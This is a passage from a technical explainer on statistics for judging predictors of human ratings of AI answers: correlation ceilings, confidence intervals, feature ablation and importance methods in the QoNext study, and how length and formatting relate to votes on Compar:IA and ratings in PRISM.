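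Comparing RMSEs across datasets can be misleading even when the rating scales have similar lengths. Dividing each RMSE by the standard deviation of the human scores shows how much the predictions improve on always predicting the average. Hashemi and colleagues' single question, calibrated to each judge, had an RMSE of 0.784 on a scale from 1 to 4, only about 4% below the 0.82 that always predicting the average would have given in their data. The ensemble's RMSE was higher, at 0.850, but if its predictions were well calibrated, it was about 45% below the error from always predicting the average.

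Dividing does not help if the ratings mean different things in different experiments. Mean opinion scores from separate experiments are not directly comparable unless researchers designed the experiments for comparison, according to an ITU recommendation summarised by Fora Soft, a video software company. One reason is that ratings depend on the mix of answers a panel sees. Pooling two such datasets counts the difference between the panels as prediction error, so computing rank correlation and error separately for each experiment is safer.

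### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

No predictor can be expected to reach a correlation of 1 with an average of 15 ratings, because another 15 people would have produced a slightly different average. Write the measured score as $Y = T + e$, where $T$ is the average that a very large panel would give and $e$ is the error from using a small one. If individual ratings of one condition have a standard deviation $s$, the variance of $e$ is $s^2/N$ for $N$ raters. A predictor that knew $T$ exactly would have a PLCC of

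$$\frac{\text{Cov}(T,\,T+e)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+s^2/N}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+s^2/N}},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the true averages across conditions. Its RMSE would be $s/\sqrt N$.

Assume that ratings of the same condition have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the true averages of different conditions have one of 1.2 points. The limits are then:

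| Ratings per condition | Highest PLCC | Lowest RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

With 15 raters, the corresponding limit for SRCC is also about 0.98 if the scores are roughly normal. Noise in the ratings therefore explains little of the shortfall at an SRCC of 0.79, or even at 0.898. It would account for only 0.067 of the plain network's squared error of 0.335, about a fifth. But the limit would drop quickly if the conditions were more alike. For a set of uniformly competent answers whose true averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, it would be 0.84 with the same 15 raters.

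The assumed values matter, and anyone with the individual ratings can replace them with a measurement. The method is to split the raters of each condition into two random halves, average the ratings in each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across conditions. If that correlation is $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives $2r/(1+r)$ as the reliability of the full average, and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability.

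The ceiling also changes how to interpret the test on new speeds and pauses, in which the SRCC fell to 0.672. For this test, Guo and colleagues used one question from the main study, with text at 0.03 or 0.06 seconds per word and a pause of one or nine seconds at one of two new positions. Three people rated each combination. These settings make 8 kinds of delivery. With four versions of the answer, there would be 32 combinations and 96 ratings, which matches the 96 rated dialogues.

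The PLCC in this test was 0.704, compared with about 0.835 on the original grid. Dividing 0.835 by the ceiling of 0.98 gives a correlation of 0.85 with the true averages. If the predictor did as well on the new settings, its PLCC would be about 0.77 against averages of three ratings and 0.66 against single ratings. The actual 0.704 lies between these, so noisier targets could explain much or all of the drop. However, the test used only one question, which is a narrow basis for any conclusion. The 95% interval for the SRCC also widens to roughly 0.42 to 0.83 if the researchers used 32 averages instead of 96 single ratings.

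### How precise is 0.898?

The revised QoNext model's SRCC of 0.898 comes from 108 test rows, and other rows would have given another figure. The sampling distribution of a high correlation is lopsided because it can't exceed 1. Fisher's transformation, which Appalachian State University's *A Test of the Equivalence of Two Correlation* uses, makes it nearly normal:

$$z = \frac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

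For 0.898, $z$ is 1.462, and the standard error is 1/√105 = 0.098. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 1.271 to 1.653. Converting both ends back with

$$r = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

gives 0.85 to 0.93. The formula is for PLCC with normal data, and intervals for SRCC should be slightly wider.

A bigger concern is that the calculation treats the 108 rows as independent. If they come from five questions with four answers each, they contain only 20 different texts. If the model underrates a text at one speed, it will probably underrate it at the others too, so five rows with the same text carry less information than five rows with different ones. In the extreme case, where the 108 rows carry no more information than 20 independent ones, the interval would be 0.76 to 0.96.

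Comparing two predictors takes another step. GPT-4o's SRCC was 0.860, and for correlations from two separate samples the university's page divides the difference between the $z$ values by its standard error:

$$\frac{1.462-1.293}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{105}+\frac{1}{105}}} = 1.22.$$

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96. But the test assumes separate samples, and the revised model and GPT-4o predicted the same 108 conditions. If the panel for one condition was unusually harsh, both predictors probably overrated that condition, which lowered both correlations. Subtracting one correlation from the other mostly cancels this shared error, but the test for separate samples still includes it in the uncertainty. Psychometrica, a site with statistical calculators, recommends using the dependence between correlations from the same sample to make the test more powerful.

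How much this helps depends on how similar the two sets of predictions are. In a standard test for two correlations that share a variable, the statistic would be about 1.6 if the revised model's predictions correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.8, and about 2.0 if they correlated at 0.9. Determining whether the two SRCCs differ significantly therefore requires the row-by-row predictions.

With those predictions, an analyst can also account for the repeated texts by resampling whole questions. The analyst draws questions at random with replacement, computes both SRCCs on the rows of the drawn questions, records the difference, and repeats this several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With only five questions, the result would be rough.

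### Which score for which use

A developer who generates several answers to a prompt and shows the best one needs a predictor that correctly ranks the answers to each prompt. KRCC suits this because it converts directly into the share of pairs in the right order. The developer should compute it for each prompt and then average the results. A single SRCC over all prompts can be high just because the predictor has learned that some prompts get better-rated answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

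When comparing two assistants' average ratings, errors on individual answers matter less than errors in the mean. In the five-answer example, the predicted average is 2.96 and the human average is 3.02, even though the RMSE is 0.86. The comparison is fair as long as the predictor's average signed error is the same for both assistants, so the analyst should check it for each one. The three correlations would not reveal a constant bias in favour of one assistant if the analyst computed them separately for each assistant.

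PLCC is most useful when the analyst intends to recalibrate the predictions, as Phi-4's would require, because it determines how much error would remain.

If a system acts on the predicted number itself, such as by withholding answers below 2.2, RMSE is the relevant score, along with the RMSE of the constant prediction. But RMSE can hide a few serious misses among many small ones, so video engineers add the outlier ratio. Fora Soft defines this as the share of items whose prediction error exceeds the 95% confidence interval of the human average. VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group*, a validation of models that predict video quality, lists it next to Spearman and regression correlations. With 15 raters and a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval is plus or minus 0.51. Three of the five predictions in the example miss by more than that, including the 2.5 for an answer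 that people rated 1.2.

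## Removing one feature at a time

Feature ablation is the usual way to find out which features a predictor depends on. The analyst removes one feature, retrains the predictor on the others, tests it on the same rows as before, and compares the scores. Retraining lets the predictor use the other features to make up for the missing one. The test rows have to stay the same because ratings in other rows might be easier or harder to predict.

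Statisticians call this method leave-one-covariate-out. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define the importance of feature $j$ as the rise in expected squared error when the analyst leaves it out:

$$\psi_j = E\big[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - E\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2\big] = \sigma^2\,(R^2 - R^2_{-j}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the best possible prediction of the rating $Y$ from all the features, $\mu_{-j}$ is the best possible prediction without feature $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ratings.

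In the first section's invented example, the correct answer was rated 4.5 without a pause and 3.7 with a seven-second pause, and the wrong answer was rated 2.1 without the pause and 1.5 with it. Linear regression on both features has an $R^2$ of 0.998. Without the accuracy feature, it predicts 3.3 for both answers without the pause and 2.6 for both with it, and $R^2$ falls by 0.914 to 0.085. Without the pause feature, it predicts 4.1 for the correct answer and 1.8 for the wrong one, and $R^2$ falls by 0.085 to 0.914.

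Accuracy changes the rating by 2.3 points and the pause by 0.7, a ratio of about 3, but the losses from removing them differ by a factor of 11 because they depend on squared effects. The losses also depend on how much each feature varies. If the pauses lasted 3, 5 or 7 seconds instead of 0 or 7, they would explain less than a quarter as much variance, though each second would still lower the rating by 0.1 points. An ablation therefore measures how much of the variation in one dataset a feature accounts for, so the features can rank differently in another dataset.

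### The ablation in QoNext

In the first version of QoNext, Guo and colleagues removed each of the five features in turn and averaged the scores over their model families.

| Feature removed | SRCC | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.787 | about 0.88 |
| Content accuracy | 0.591 | above 0.982 |
| Output speed | 0.736 | 0.939 |
| Latency duration | 0.781 to 0.784 | 0.982 |
| Latency position | 0.781 to 0.784 | 0.970 |
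| Information density | 0.781 to 0.784 | below 0.970 |

The text of that version misquotes the full model's scores, taking them from the row for the model without latency position. A reader who used 0.970 as the baseline RMSE would conclude that removing output speed improves the predictions.

Measured by SRCC, accuracy matters most, speed comes second, and the other three features make almost no difference. By a standard test for comparing two correlations on the same rows, with about 94 test rows, removing accuracy lowers SRCC by about four standard errors and removing speed lowers it by about two. Removing any of the other three lowers it by 0.003 to 0.006, at most about half a standard error, which is too little to rank them. These estimates treat the rows as independent, but many rows share a text, so the evidence for speed is weaker than two standard errors would suggest.

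When the features are ranked by RMSE, accuracy still comes first, but latency duration and latency position come next, ahead of speed. This is hard to reconcile with the SRCCs. Removing latency duration raised the squared error from about 0.77 to 0.96. By the formula in the previous section, the ratings these models predicted had a standard deviation of at most about 1.55 points, so the extra error is at least 8% of their variance. Losing that much information should have lowered the PLCC from 0.83 to 0.78 or less, and the SRCC by roughly as much, but the SRCC fell by at most 0.006.

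Most of the extra error therefore probably comes from predictions with the wrong average or spread, which a straight-line correction would fix. Removing a feature that is unrelated to the others shouldn't cause either problem in a well-fitted model. Automatic tuning may be the cause, if it chose different settings for the models with a feature removed. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) avoided this in ablations on simulated data by choosing the settings once, with all features, and reusing them, though they point out that those settings may suit the smaller models badly. Another possible cause is a new draw of test questions for each run. Each model's average signed error would show whether its predictions had shifted. Until someone publishes those errors, the order by SRCC is safer.

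### The losses do not add up

Suppose the features are independent of each other and their effects simply add. The full model's $R^2$ is then a sum with one term per feature,

$$R^2 = \sum_j \frac{\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)}{\text{Var}(Y)},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$. Removing a feature deletes its term and leaves the others alone, so the losses must add up to the total. In the invented example they do: 0.914 + 0.085 is 0.998, apart from rounding.

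QoNext should come close to this, because the researchers set the features independently and linear regression did about as well as more flexible models. But the full model's squared PLCC is about 0.69, and the five losses in squared PLCC add up to only about 0.32, which leaves 0.37 that no single feature accounts for. The rule holds only roughly for squared SRCCs, but they have the same problem, with losses that add up to about 0.37 out of 0.62.

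The row without accuracy is the most puzzling. Removing speed, density and the two latency features one at a time lowers squared SRCC by a combined total of about 0.10. A model with only those four features should therefore reach an SRCC of about 0.3, but it reached 0.591. Either the remaining features contained information about accuracy, or they overlapped so much that removing any one of them made little difference.

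### How overlapping features hide each other

Consider two features that each correlate at 0.5 with the rating and at 0.9 with each other. In ordinary chat logs these could be the number of words in an answer and the time it takes to appear. Each alone explains 0.5² = 25% of the variance. Together they explain

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2} = \frac{0.25+0.25-0.45}{0.19} \approx 0.26,$$

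where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their correlations with the rating and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between them. Removing either feature costs about 1 percentage point. Removing both costs 26. Someone who looked only at the single ablations would conclude that neither length nor delivery time has much to do with the ratings.

If two features are perfectly correlated, removing either one doesn't make predictions worse, however well both predict, as *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes. Ablation can also rank features in the wrong order. In an example from *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026), two features are noisy copies of one strong signal, and a third is weaker but unrelated to them. Ablation ranks the third feature first because the model can still use one copy when the other is removed.

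Overlap can also make the losses too large. Suppose people like detail but dislike length, and longer answers contain more detail. Say detail correlates at 0.5 with the rating, length at 0, and the two at 0.6 with each other. Together they explain 39% of the variance. Removing length lowers that by 14 points, even though length predicts nothing on its own, because the model uses it to separate detailed answers from merely long ones. Removing detail loses all 39 points, so the losses add up to 53.

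The choice of model can also add error. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome with a known weight of 5 on one feature and fitted ordinary random forests to it. As they raised the correlation between that feature and 20 others, the forests increasingly underestimated its importance. Fitting a linear regression first, then a forest to its errors, largely solved the problem.

### What the principal component analysis can show

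QoNext's features could be correlated in the data, even though the researchers varied them independently, because only 1,020 of the 7,776 possible conditions have ratings. Guo and colleagues published a principal component analysis that helps to check this, although they used it for another purpose.

They took it as evidence that accuracy and speed dominate users' overall impression, because these two have the largest weights in the first component. But as with the personality types, the analysis leaves out the ratings, so the components would be the same if every participant had chosen ratings at random.

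They also interpret the first two components' share of the variance, slightly more than 40%, as a sign that a few components capture much of the variation in ratings. But the first two components of five unrelated features would account for about that share, whatever people thought of the answers.

(The published formula does not standardise the features. Without that step, latency duration would make up about 82% of the total variance, simply because its unit is seconds and it ranges from 3 to 7. The reported 40% therefore implies that the researchers did standardise.)

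The same figure does limit how much the features can overlap. Five features, each standardised to a variance of 1, have a total variance of 5. If two of them have a correlation of $r$, their sum or difference, suitably scaled, has a variance of $1+|r|$. Any third feature adds a perpendicular direction with a variance of 1. The first two components hold at least as much variance as any two perpendicular directions, so if their share of the total is $s$,

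$$5s \ge 2 + |r|, \qquad\text{or}\qquad |r| \le 5s - 2.$$

With a share of 42%, no two features can correlate above 0.10. If two features would explain 50% and 15% of the variance when independent, a correlation of 0.10 between them would make the losses from removing each one add up to about 0.06 less than the total. Overlap across the whole dataset is therefore far too small to explain a gap of 0.37.

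### Other explanations for the gap

Interactions between features would raise the sum of the losses, which is the wrong direction. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the outcome is the product of two independent features plus noise. Neither feature predicts the outcome alone, so removing either one removes all of the predictive power, and the two losses add up to twice the total. If speed matters more for good answers than for bad ones, QoNext's losses should add up to more than 0.69.

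Chance is a more plausible explanation. In 94 rows, independent features typically correlate at about 0.1 by accident, and larger accidental correlations are possible with only five questions. The squared SRCC without accuracy is 0.35, while the other losses imply about 0.10. If the test rows are independent, the standard error of the 0.35 is about 0.08, so the excess of 0.25 is about three standard errors. If the rows carry only as much information as the 20 texts behind them, the standard error is about 0.17 and the excess is about one and a half standard errors. An unlucky test set could therefore explain much of the gap, especially if each ablation used new questions.

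The model without accuracy may also have been able to infer it from another column, such as an identifier for each of the four versions of an answer. AutoGluon uses every column it receives unless the analyst excludes some, so this mistake is easy to make. Nothing in the published description suggests that it happened, but it would produce the pattern in the table, because removing accuracy would then reduce performance by less than accuracy really contributes.

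Training a predictor on accuracy alone would help distinguish these explanations. If its squared PLCC is near 0.6, removing accuracy caused only a small loss because something else in the data or the test compensated for it. If it is near 0.3, the other four features together must explain much more than their separate losses imply. The first result seems more likely, because the overall ratings correlate at 0.93 with the content ratings, and the researchers varied the content mainly by changing its accuracy.

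Five features have only 32 subsets, including the empty one, so anyone with the public dataset could fit a model to each subset and test the models by cross-validation over questions. They should also publish the correlations between the features in each set of test rows. If the losses from removing each feature add up to roughly the total, the original gap came from the test set or from a mistake in the procedure.

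### Removing groups, shuffling and averaging

When features overlap, as length and formatting do in votes between assistants, analysts have several alternatives to removing one feature at a time. The simplest is to remove related features together, as *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) recommends. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest removing one feature, then also the one most correlated with it, and so on, and plotting the loss at each step. In the example of word count and delivery time, the loss would jump from 1 point to 26 at the second step, which reveals the overlap. But the jump doesn't show which of the two features people respond to, and apart from noise, the loss can only grow as more features are removed.

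Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, remove the feature of interest and all the features that correlate with it, then measure how much accuracy improves when they add back only that feature. In a dataset of wheat seeds, the usual analysis gave compactness almost no importance because it is a function of area and perimeter, which were also in the data. The correction gave it a small positive value. However, this method credits several features with the same information. Word count and delivery time would each get 25 points, or 50 in total, though together they explain 26.

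Permutation importance avoids retraining. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the test rows, so that they no longer match the ratings, and records how much worse the model predicts. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) applied this method to models of how people behave in experimental games. It measured the rise in RMSE on new data and repeated the shuffle 30 times to see how much the result depended on chance.

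Shuffling a feature creates combinations that never occur, such as a 400-word answer that appears as quickly as a single sentence. The model has no data on such cases, so its errors on them are a poor measure of the feature's importance. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) describes this problem. It can also arise when the overlap between features is less obvious. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes it for image measurements, one of which is calculated from several others.

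*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines a version called conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only in ways that preserve its relationship with the others. This avoids the impossible combinations but brings back the masking, because the feature can vary little once the others are fixed. Ordinary shuffling would be safe for QoNext, since any speed can occur with any content and any pause. It would also be a way to check the ablation with little extra work, because it needs no new tuning.

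The third alternative is to average over many ablations. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, credits feature $j$ with its average contribution over all orders in which the analyst could add the features:

$$\sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The sum runs over all subsets $S$ of the other features, $p$ is the number of features, and $v(S)$ is the variance that the features in $S$ explain. With two features, this is the average of the variance a feature explains alone and the drop in explained variance when it is removed, so the value for word count is (0.25 + 0.013)/2 = 0.13.

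| Method | Each feature | Both added up |
|---|---|---|
| Feature used alone | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Removal and retraining | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Shuffling without retraining | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Shapley value | 0.13 | 0.26 |

All four rows describe the same two features, which together explain 0.26. The last two rows are similar by coincidence. If a feature in a linear model is unrelated to the others, its Shapley value equals the loss from removing it, and shuffling it gives exactly twice that loss.

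Shapley values always add up to the total, which is convenient but would have hidden the gap in QoNext's results. They can also credit a feature that has no effect. Suppose only word count affects the rating and explains 25% of its variance, while delivery time has a correlation of 0.9 with word count. Delivery time then gets 10 of those 25 percentage points. That is a fair description of what delivery time can predict, but making the text appear faster would not improve the rating.

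Verdinelli and Wasserman advise against Shapley values for general use, both for this reason and because of the computation involved. With many features the analyst has to sample subsets, and accurate estimates can take thousands of refits. They prefer to divide the loss from removal by the share of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For word count this gives 0.013/0.19 = 0.07, the square of its standardised weight. In a linear model the result does not depend on the overlap between features, but the division also multiplies any error in the loss, by about five for word count and by more as the overlap grows. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) is more critical of removal, arguing that it tests only one subset per feature and misses the value of a group of features.

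Yasenov and Adams-Cohen instead choose the measure based on the decision the developer faces, which seems right. A developer who already records length and speed, and is deciding whether to pay people to judge density too, needs to know how much worse the predictions get without density. A developer who can collect only one measurement needs to know how well each feature predicts ratings alone. Shapley values suit the case where several measurements capture the same quality and the developer wants to divide the credit among them. A developer can't tell from any of these numbers how changing a feature would affect ratings, unless the data come from an experiment.

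Even with the right measure, a feature ranking from limited data is approximate. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran simulations with 200 or 1,000 training rows and ranked features by removing them one at a time. For boosted trees, the correlation between this ranking and the true one averaged 0.74 to 0.78 when the effects were nonlinear, and 0.65 to 0.71 when only interactions mattered.

### Removing parts of the model

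Guo and colleagues also ran an ablation study in the 2026 revision of QoNext, but they removed parts of the neural network instead of features. They trained each variant five times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights among other things. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for the overall rating.

| Variant | SRCC | PLCC | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.898 ± 0.005 | 0.912 ± 0.003 | 0.445 ± 0.006 |
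| Without the pause correction | 0.896 ± 0.006 | 0.910 ± 0.004 | 0.450 ± 0.010 |
| Without the gated interaction | 0.894 ± 0.004 | 0.903 ± 0.004 | 0.455 ± 0.010 |
| Plain average of the text instead of attention | 0.897 ± 0.004 | 0.906 ± 0.004 | 0.461 ± 0.014 |

All the differences in SRCC are smaller than the complete model's standard deviation across seeds. Averaging five runs reduces this variation, but even the largest difference, 0.004 for the gated interaction, is only about 1.4 standard errors. The clearest result is the drop in PLCC from 0.912 to 0.903 without that interaction, which is about four standard errors. RMSE rises by about 2.3 standard errors without attention, a weighted average in which the network learns how much each part of the text should count. These standard errors reflect only the randomness of training. All the runs used the same 108 test rows, so other questions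 could give different results.

A small loss in this table usually means that the network has another way to use the same information. Without the gated interaction, the network still adds separate contributions from content and speed, so the result suggests that the two effects are nearly additive but doesn't show how much speed matters. Without attention, the network still processes the whole text. The revision doesn't test the predictor with either speed or the text removed entirely.

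Latency duration and latency position enter the network only through the pause correction, so removing it removes both features at once, and neither can hide the effect of removing the other. SRCC then falls by 0.002 and RMSE rises by 0.005, both within the noise across seeds. In the first version, removing either feature alone raised RMSE by about 0.1. The newer result supports the ranking of features by SRCC, in which pauses hardly matter, at least among answers that all pause for three to seven seconds.

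## Length, formatting and accuracy in naturally occurring answers

QoNext's ablation ranks accuracy as the most important feature, but Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o make half of the answers deliberately wrong and kept all of them to a similar length. Ordinary answers vary a lot in length and layout, and few contain mistakes as blatant as advice to criticise yourself every day. Length and formatting help predict which ordinary answers people prefer. Most of the studies that found this did not check whether the answers were correct, so they can't show whether accuracy or length predicts preference better.

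### Adding features to the Bradley-Terry model

Arenas such as Chatbot Arena collect votes, and the Bradley-Terry model turns these into a strength $\beta$ for each assistant. The probability that assistant A beats assistant B depends on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B).$$

To find out whether bold text or length also predicts votes, an analyst adds the differences between the two answers:

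$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is A's value on feature $f$ minus B's, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight on that feature. A single logistic regression estimates all the strengths and weights.

Papers usually convert the weights into changes in the odds, which are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. One extra standard deviation of a feature multiplies the odds by $e^{\gamma_f}$. If $\gamma_f$ is 0.104, the odds rise by 11%, so an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature than an otherwise equally strong opponent wins 52.6% of the votes instead of 50%.

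Anything the two answers share, such as the prompt, cancels out. Each assistant's strength term accounts for its general quality and habits. If an assistant wins often and always uses a lot of bold text, the regression can attribute the wins to the assistant's strength. The weight on bold then depends on whether assistants do better when they use more bold text, relative to their opponent, than they usually do. But an answer may be longer than usual because it is more complete or more likely to be correct, and the weight on length will include that benefit.

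### Votes on Compar:IA

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this model to Compar:IA, an arena the French government launched in October 2024. They used 137,293 votes on conversations in French, excluded ties, and measured only the text on the screen when the person voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

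| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% |

The full model adds length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure, and covers the 127,092 votes with data on all of these. Most of the formatting estimates shrink from left to right because answers with headers usually have bold text and lists too, and long answers have more of all three. If the full model left out the assistants' strengths, its estimate for bold would be 29.1%, so much of the raw pattern comes from differences between assistants.

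Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, averaged over the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues chose this measure because the share of different words in a whole text falls as the text gets longer. The estimate stays above 11% when they ignore common function words or capitalised words, so names alone don't explain it. Vocabulary variety may partly measure information density, since an answer that repeats itself within a few sentences scores low.

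However, the full model also includes the share of different words in the whole answer, with an estimate of −26.3%. If two answers have the same overall share but one has more variety within each stretch, that answer is probably longer. The 16.8% could therefore include some effect of length that the model's linear term misses. Refitting the model without the overall share would show how large that effect is.

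Length and the language measures add little to the prediction of individual votes. With strengths and formatting, the model classifies 63.5% of votes correctly. Adding length raises this to 63.7%, and adding the language measures raises it to 64.2%. The total gain is about 900 votes out of 127,092. The researchers measured it on the same votes they used to fit the model, so it would probably be smaller on new ones.

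*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a much larger gain from similar features. Oprea and Bâra trained ten reward models on a public dataset of votes from the AI company Anthropic, then added length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt as features. ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores above a randomly chosen rejected one, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Their baseline models used only the text, while the Compar:IA baseline already included the assistants' strengths and the formatting. The two measures also differ, so the gains are not directly comparable.

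### Is formatting a bias or a sign of quality?

If bold text merely distracts voters, adjusting for it should bring an arena's ranking closer to independent tests of capability. Adjusting with the full model moves 36 of the 116 assistants by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rises by 43 places and gpt-oss-120b falls by 48.

The adjusted ranking does not agree better with benchmarks than the original. For the 38 assistants that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the index was 0.717 before adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 with the full model. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues tested, and the full model lowered it on six. All these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the seven results are not independent because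 many of the same assistants appear in several benchmarks. The results are slight evidence that formatting is a sign of quality, and they do not support the idea that the adjusted ranking measures capability better.

Voters also seem to reward formatting where it is useful. The estimate for code blocks is +13% for coding requests and −6% for writing tasks. The estimate for bold text is positive in eight of nine kinds of task, all except translation, where emphasis has little purpose. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the tasks by keywords without validating the results.

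In the full model, bold text raises the odds by 15.8% when people vote after one exchange but by only 3.1% when they vote after several. The estimate for vocabulary variety hardly changes. People may rely less on layout once they have seen more of an assistant's answers, but the drop is hard to interpret because people also choose which conversations to continue, and those conversations may differ in other ways.

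Feature weights from one arena don't transfer reliably to another. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, then collected votes on the assistants in two rounds. They divided each difference between two answers by the total for both, so 200 words against 100 counts for more than 1,100 against 1,000.

| Feature | Weight in round 1 | Weight in round 2 |
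|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| List items | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Bold text | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Headers | −0.01 | 0.12 |

The first round alone suggests that lists and bold text matter more than length, while the second suggests that length matters most. The agents had retrained their assistants between rounds, and with about 800 and 1,100 votes the intervals are wide. The evidence that longer answers win more often is stronger. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were close in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

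### Ratings in PRISM

Length also comes first in PRISM, where people gave ratings from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues fitted 29,347 of these ratings, from 1,396 people, with

$$s = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_m + \pi_p + \varepsilon.$$

The rating $s$ depends on a constant $\alpha_c$ for the conversation, the twelve text features $x_k$, a constant $\mu_m$ for the model that wrote the answer, a constant $\pi_p$ for the answer's position on the screen, and an error term $\varepsilon$. Because $\alpha_c$ accounts for a generous rater or an easy question, the feature weights reflect only differences between answers to the same prompt.

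| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |

These are modest effects. A typical participant's ratings of answers to one prompt spanned 52 points.

The model and the position alone explain 19.5% of the variation between answers to the same prompt. Adding the seven text proxies for surveyed qualities raises this to 22.6%, adding the other five features instead, including length, raises it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raises it to 25.6%. Which model wrote the answer therefore explains more of the variation than all twelve features add. Each model's constant also includes its average accuracy, so accuracy could substantially affect these ratings without appearing in the list of features.

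In later turns, participants chose between two answers from the same model, which removes differences between models. The weight on length was still positive, at 1.84 points. The weights from the first turn predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

PRISM's answers were short, with a median of 57 words, compared with 691 tokens on Compar:IA. This may help explain why length matters so much in PRISM. When Zilinskas and colleagues split their data by length, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by only 6.3% among longer ones.

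### How much people differ

Chen and colleagues estimated how much the weight on length varies from person to person, after separating lasting differences between people from differences between one person's conversations. The average weight is 0.23, and the lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.17 on the same scale. If those differences follow a normal curve, about 9% of people give length a negative weight, even though the average is positive.

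Identifying those people is much harder because there is too little data on each one. A typical participant had six conversations with about four rated answers each, and the regression estimates twelve weights. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations in which people had lasting differences of the estimated size gave correlations of at most 0.04, so the low correlation doesn't show that the differences are unreal.

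Personal information therefore improves predictions very little. A linear model with the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding what a person had written about length or formatting after other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 800. Adding the person's record of liking particular models helped equally. Other personal information helped less, and demographic data made the predictions worse. Replacing the linear model with boosted trees, still without personal information, raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by 1.11 points.

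A follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026), re-recruited 530 of the participants two years later. Training a model on one person's own preferences gave only marginal gains over training it on everyone's. A developer with a few conversations per user would probably do better to improve the shared predictor first, though that could change with hundreds of ratings per user.

### What people say matters to them

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote before their conversations about what they wanted from an AI system. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and no other value appeared in more than 23%. Participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted cited sources, others wanted several points of view, and a few wanted the truth even where it is unpopular.

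The survey ratings in PRISM show a similar pattern. On average, participants rated the importance of being factual and informative at 88.7 out of 100, slightly below being helpful and relevant (89.6) and well above reflecting the user's own values (54.2). These priorities hardly predict a person's weights on the text proxies from Chen and colleagues. When someone ranked a quality one standard deviation higher, the weight on its proxy rose by 0.09 points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). When other people's perceptions of the model replaced the proxy, the weight rose by 0.93 points.

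The survey did not ask about length, and a person's relative priorities did not predict how much they rewarded it, but people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. To learn how long an answer someone wants, a developer should ask about length rather than infer it from other preferences, such as a preference for creativity.

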